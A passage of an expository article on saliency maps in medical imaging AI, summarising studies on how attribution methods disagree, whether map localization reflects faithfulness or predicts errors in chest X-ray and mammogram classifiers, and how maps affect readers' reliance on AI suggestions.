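The explanation readers see also depends on which attribution method the developer chose. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites a study in which 84 percent of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Chapagai and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to the same decisions and measured how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. For a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's values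 had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.22 with those of LIME and SHAP. For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's values correlated well with SHAP's (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME's correlations with the other two were lower (0.06 to 0.45).

The choice of attribution method can also reverse a comparison between networks. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, with final accuracies between 93.6 and 97.3 percent. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training. To exclude changes caused by corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the average overlap between the old and new highlighted areas, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Both attribution methods are variants of Grad-CAM.

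| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

A developer would conclude that fine-tuning had changed InceptionV3 the least if they used LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 the least if they used Grad-CAM++. Low overlap between the maps from before and after fine-tuning is not necessarily a fault, since fine-tuning may have changed what the network uses. But the two methods weight the network's internal signals differently, and the maps don't show which weighting suits the reader's question. Elangovan and Ting therefore want developers to name the attribution method whenever they tell a regulator that a model's explanations are stable.

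### Scoring a map against a radiologist's outline

Medical studies usually judge saliency maps by localization, which means how well the highlighted area matches the area an expert has marked. The most common score is the hit rate in the pointing game, which is the share of images where the map's highest point falls inside the marked area. Other studies use the share of the map's total score that falls inside the marked area, or the overlap between the marked and highlighted areas.

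These scores partly depend on the size of the target. A random point hits a large outline more often than a small one, and a heatmap with few cells cannot place its peak precisely. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) combined maps from several layers of a network, including layers with a finer grid, which raised the pointing-game hit rate by 21 points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

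Localization also measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that a faithful map gets a low localization score if the classifier relies on the object's surroundings, as the tag classifier does.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues tested whether better localization brings better faithfulness. They trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They trained a second network with the added goal that flipping or cropping an image should flip or crop its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The training did not use the tumour outlines, so any improvement in localization was a side effect.

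| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores rose, but faithfulness improved on one test, worsened on another and was tied on the third. Each network was trained with a single random seed, and the differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between groups of patients. The experiment therefore shows a large gain in localization without a clear gain in faithfulness, but it does not show that faithfulness stayed the same.

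The ordinary network identified 94.9 percent of pituitary tumours, but the peak of its Grad-CAM map hit the tumour only 7.1 percent of the time. Grad-CAM may have missed what the network used, or the network may have used something other than the tumour. The second explanation is plausible because, as Akter and colleagues point out, earlier work had shown that the tumour types in this collection can be predicted from the rest of the image. For example, the images come from different positions in the head, and position is related to tumour type.

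### Correct decisions with highlights in an unexpected place

A perfectly faithful saliency map can reveal errors only if the part of the image a model uses is related to whether the model is right. Venugopal (2020) gives an example in which the two are unrelated. Two classifiers detect strokes in brain scans. One classifier's heatmaps mark the damaged tissue, and the other's mark a blocked blood vessel. The second classifier would score poorly against outlines of the damaged tissue, although a blocked vessel is good evidence of a stroke.

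Venugopal therefore checked two chest X-ray models in two steps. The first step compared the location given by the model with a radiologist's box around the disease. If they did not match, a radiologist looked for a medical reason why the model might have used its location. The radiologist found no such reason in 16 of one model's 120 correct detections and 2 of the other's 90. The model with fewer unexplained locations also missed more disease, finding 57 percent of cases compared with 76 percent.

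These counts cover only correct decisions. Researchers have to compare correct decisions with wrong ones to find out whether an odd location is a sign of error.

### 303,768 decisions from three sites

Chapagai and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi treated as one site. They counted each pairing of an X-ray with one of up to 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

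For 520 findings at Stanford, the researchers compared Grad-CAM with radiologists who had marked the most representative point of each finding. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the finding in 57.5 percent of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the transformer, compared with 88.8 percent for the radiologists' points. Saporta and others introduced this benchmark in 2022, and Elangovan and Ting report that all seven methods in that study, including Grad-CAM, were significantly worse than radiologists at locating findings.

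The 57.5 percent includes findings that the network failed to detect, which its map is unlikely to highlight. At Stanford, the convolutional network's hit rate was 54.1 percent for all outlined findings and 68.7 percent for those it had flagged as present. The same restriction lowered the transformer's hit rate from 36.8 to 15.1 percent. Results also varied greatly between findings. The convolutional network's map hit an enlarged heart 96.4 percent of the time at the NIH, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3 percent in Hanoi.

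The main question was whether a map can warn of an error when nobody knows the right answer. Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A map that gives every pixel the same score has E = 1. If the chest covers 60 percent of the image and receives 90 percent of the score, E is 1.5. If a model makes more mistakes when it relies on pixels outside the chest, wrong flags should have lower E than correct ones. Between 47 and 66 percent of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

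The next table shows how well different signals separated the convolutional network's correct flags from its wrong ones. The figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Confidence" is the distance between the network's score and the threshold for a flag. The last column shows the effect of adding E to an error detector that already used both confidence and the change in the prediction when the X-ray is mirrored.

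| Site | E alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding E |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, E alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it changed the detector's result by at most 0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the study rules out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. This limit also holds for decisions that a finding was absent. It applies to a detector fitted at the NIH and used elsewhere, as would be necessary at a hospital with no labelled cases of its own.

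In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the highest E lowered it to 50.3 percent. At the NIH, selecting by E gave a slightly higher error rate than keeping every flag.

### Why the warning sign reversed

At the NIH, the convolutional network's flags were slightly more likely to be wrong when the map was more concentrated on the chest, once confidence was taken into account. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right. The detector had learned the NIH pattern, so it wrongly treated concentration on the chest as a sign of error in Hanoi.

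Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart are always concentrated and maps for small lesions are always diffuse. Suppose also that 40 percent of heart flags and 60 percent of lesion flags are correct at one hospital, and the reverse at another. A concentrated map then suggests an error at the first hospital and a correct decision at the second, even though correct and wrong flags for the same finding have identical maps. The data fit this account fairly well. Within single findings, the median result for E was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to guessing. The NIH labels are also noisy because a program extracted them from written reports, so some apparent false alarms there may be real findings.

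Refitting the detector with labelled cases from each site did not reliably improve results for flags, but it did improve detection of missed findings, by up to 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. In the convolutional network, missed findings tended to have more concentrated saliency maps than correct negatives, probably because the network had found real evidence that fell just short of the threshold.

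The study does not rule out a better signal, since E only measures whether the highlights fall on the chest. A map can have a high E even if it marks the left lung when the disease is in the right. A radiologist might catch that mistake, but the study did not include readers. The results still count against the simplest version of the claim, that a model is more likely to be correct when it uses the right part of the body. The maps were also not arbitrary, since both networks passed a randomization test.

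### A class activation map as a rearranged score

For many convolutional networks, including DenseNet-121, there is also a mathematical reason why the map adds less than it seems to. These networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. Let Aₖ(u, v) be the value of feature map k at position (u, v) on a grid of H by W cells, w_kc its weight for class c, and b_c a constant. The score is

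z_c = b_c + Σₖ w_kc · (1/HW) Σ_uv Aₖ(u, v)

The order of the two sums does not matter, so we can first add up the weighted feature maps at each position:

z_c = b_c + (1/HW) Σ_uv M_c(u, v), where M_c(u, v) = Σₖ w_kc Aₖ(u, v)

M_c is called the class activation map. Multiplying out gives

Σ_uv M_c(u, v) = HW · (z_c − b_c)

The values of the map therefore add up to the class score, apart from the constants. Grad-CAM produces the same map with its negative values set to zero. The gradient of z_c with respect to Aₖ(u, v) is w_kc/HW at every position, so Grad-CAM gives each feature map that weight, and its heatmap is ReLU(M_c)/HW.

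Suppose the grid has four cells and b_c is 0. The maps (4, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (6, −2, 0, 0) all have an average of 1, so all three images get a score of 1. Because the score is the average of the map's values, a strong highlight does not independently confirm a high score. Before rescaling, Grad-CAM would replace the −2 in the last map with 0, hiding the evidence against the class.

The location of the evidence is still new information, because the score does not determine which cell contained the 4. Chapagai and colleagues make this point themselves, and found that E was almost uncorrelated with confidence for flagged findings. In their experiments, though, the location did not help to detect errors. They suggest this is because a confident false alarm comes from strong but misleading evidence, which lies in the chest just as real evidence does. The transformer has no pooling step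 of this kind and gave the same result, so the finding does not depend on the equation.

### Dense breasts and missed lesions

A map can also miss the disease more often for some patients than for others. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, studied this in 1,345 mammogram views with cancer from 751 patients. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a tumour. The study used three convolutional networks trained to tell malignant from benign lesions. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the cancer or within 5 millimetres of it in 44 percent of dense breasts and 58 percent of others.

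Since hit rates depend on the size of the lesion, Jaheen also used a score that corrects for it:

energy lift = log₂(average map value inside the lesion / average map value in the rest of the breast)

A uniform map has a lift of 0 for a lesion of any size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of the lesion's average saliency to that of the rest of the breast. If a lesion covers 2 percent of the breast and receives 8 percent of the map's total, its average is 4 times the overall average and the rest of the breast's is 0.94 times, so the lift is about 2.1 bits.

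The two groups also had different kinds of cancer. In dense breasts, 58.7 percent of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8 percent in other breasts. Maps of calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than maps of solid lumps. The table shows the gap in map scores between dense and other breasts, before and after adjusting for the type and size of the lesion and several other factors. Negative numbers mean worse maps in dense breasts.

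| Method | Lift, unadjusted | Lift, adjusted | Hits per 100, unadjusted | Hits per 100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

After adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in lift, and most of it came from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the effects of the other factors differ between methods, none of the adjusted gaps was significant. Adjustment doesn't change the maps that patients get, and the right adjustment is debatable, because dense tissue may hide solid lumps and leave mostly calcifications to be found. In that case, density makes the maps worse partly by changing which types of lesion are found, and adjusting for lesion type hides that part of its effect.

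The audit then tested whether the maps or the networks caused the gap. Jaheen filled in each lesion with the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the cancer score fell, and subtracted the average fall from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. Maps from networks with random weights had no gap, so the trained networks contributed to it. A map that highlights tissue beside the cancer may therefore accurately show that the network relied less on the cancer. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts, but also adjusting for their accuracy and confidence on each image explained little of the gap in the maps.

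### Whether readers catch the errors

The strongest evidence on how saliency maps affect readers comes from experiments that compare people's performance with and without them. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of those, 55.3 percent found a benefit, 70.2 percent found no effect and 29.8 percent found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a single study can report different results for different tasks or images. Small effects are also counted the same as large ones, and only about half of all 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

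How much saliency maps help people depends more on the task than on the attribution method. Müller found the most consistent benefits when people had to detect a bias or a fault in a model. Maps rarely helped people classify images, whether of everyday objects, similar bird species or medical scans. They helped people judge the model mostly when it was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the model was right, whereas a safeguard has to help when the model is wrong.

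Müller describes three experiments by Colin and others in which saliency maps helped participants predict a classifier's output only in some cases. The maps helped when the classifier was biased and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help participants predict when a classifier would confuse two similar species of fox. The maps for correct and incorrect answers looked almost the same because the classifier relied on the fox in both cases, and a map shows where the evidence is but not how the classifier used it.

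Maps can also make people agree with a model when they should not. Müller cites several studies in which people accepted more wrong predictions after seeing a map, and one in which medical experts diagnosed disease in healthy images.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. A program suggested one finding for each X-ray and was right 70 percent of the time. Equal numbers of X-rays came with no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained, and the researchers used these ratings to divide the explanations into better and worse halves.

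Accuracy differed significantly depending on whether the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, but over all X-rays the kind of explanation made no significant difference. When a wrong suggestion came with a good map, or a right suggestion with a poor one, readers were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. When the map's quality did match the suggestion, readers with maps alone were only about 2 points more accurate than those with no explanation. Adding text to a matching map raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points.

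This result supports part of the claim, since readers do doubt a suggestion when its map is poor. But that doubt helps only if poor maps come with wrong decisions, and in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the maps for wrong flags were usually as plausible as those for correct ones. The comparison is indirect because one study judged maps by radiologists' ratings and the other by the share of highlights on the chest. Kayser and colleagues also chose their X-rays to include many explanations of every quality, so mismatches may be more or less common in practice.

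When the suggestion was wrong, readers given only written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than readers given saliency maps. Readers still preferred the text and judged the version with maps to be 17 percent less accurate, although the suggestions were equally accurate in both. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance.

Two other medical studies reported benefits, but their designs make it hard to attribute them to the maps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists raised their accuracy on 912 images from 96.7 to 99.9 percent when using Grad-CAM. They always read each image first without the map and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from looking twice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94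 radiographers and students a heatmap after their first judgment of an X-ray, followed by the classifier's diagnosis. This feedback improved accuracy, except when the classifier was wrong or when students examined X-rays with a fracture or other abnormality. The classifier was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so the first exception covers a large share of the cases.

A saliency map would have to overcome readers' strong tendency to follow advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Even very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

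### Maps as leads for a second test

Saliency maps are easier to defend when the reader is a developer looking for a fault in a model. A developer can examine many maps, form a suspicion and test it, whereas a doctor needs to know whether one decision is wrong. Professional developers interviewed in two of the studies Müller reviewed used maps to spot suspicious highlights and form hypotheses about what the model relied on.

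The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a planted shortcut. It adds a small white square to the top left corner of every training photograph of a car, leaves the cat photographs unchanged, and trains a classifier on both. On test photographs with the square, the peak of the map landed on it 96 percent of the time for the gradient and 100 percent for Grad-CAM. On photographs without the square, the peak still landed in that corner 56 percent of the time for the gradient and 92 percent for Grad-CAM. These highlights may be correct, since the absence of the square is evidence for "cat".

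This is an easy case because the square is conspicuous, always in the same place, and known to the person reading the map. The methods that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested in 2022 were ineffective when users did not know what the shortcut was. Even people who find a shortcut may keep some trust in the classifier. In two studies that Müller describes, participants with maps became less willing to recommend a biased classifier but did not reject it altogether. Some developers also stopped searching once a few examples seemed to reveal a problem.

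A second test can show whether the model relies on a suspicious region that the maps highlight. If the maps of the tag classifier keep marking the corner of the scan, a developer can erase the tag from scans of diseased patients and paste it onto scans of healthy ones. If the prediction changes to healthy when the tag is erased and to diseased when it is added, the classifier relies on the tag. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar check on the newsgroup classifier when they removed words such as "Posting" and tested the retrained model on new web pages. In both cases, even an imperfect map can be useful because the developer only needs it to choose what to test.
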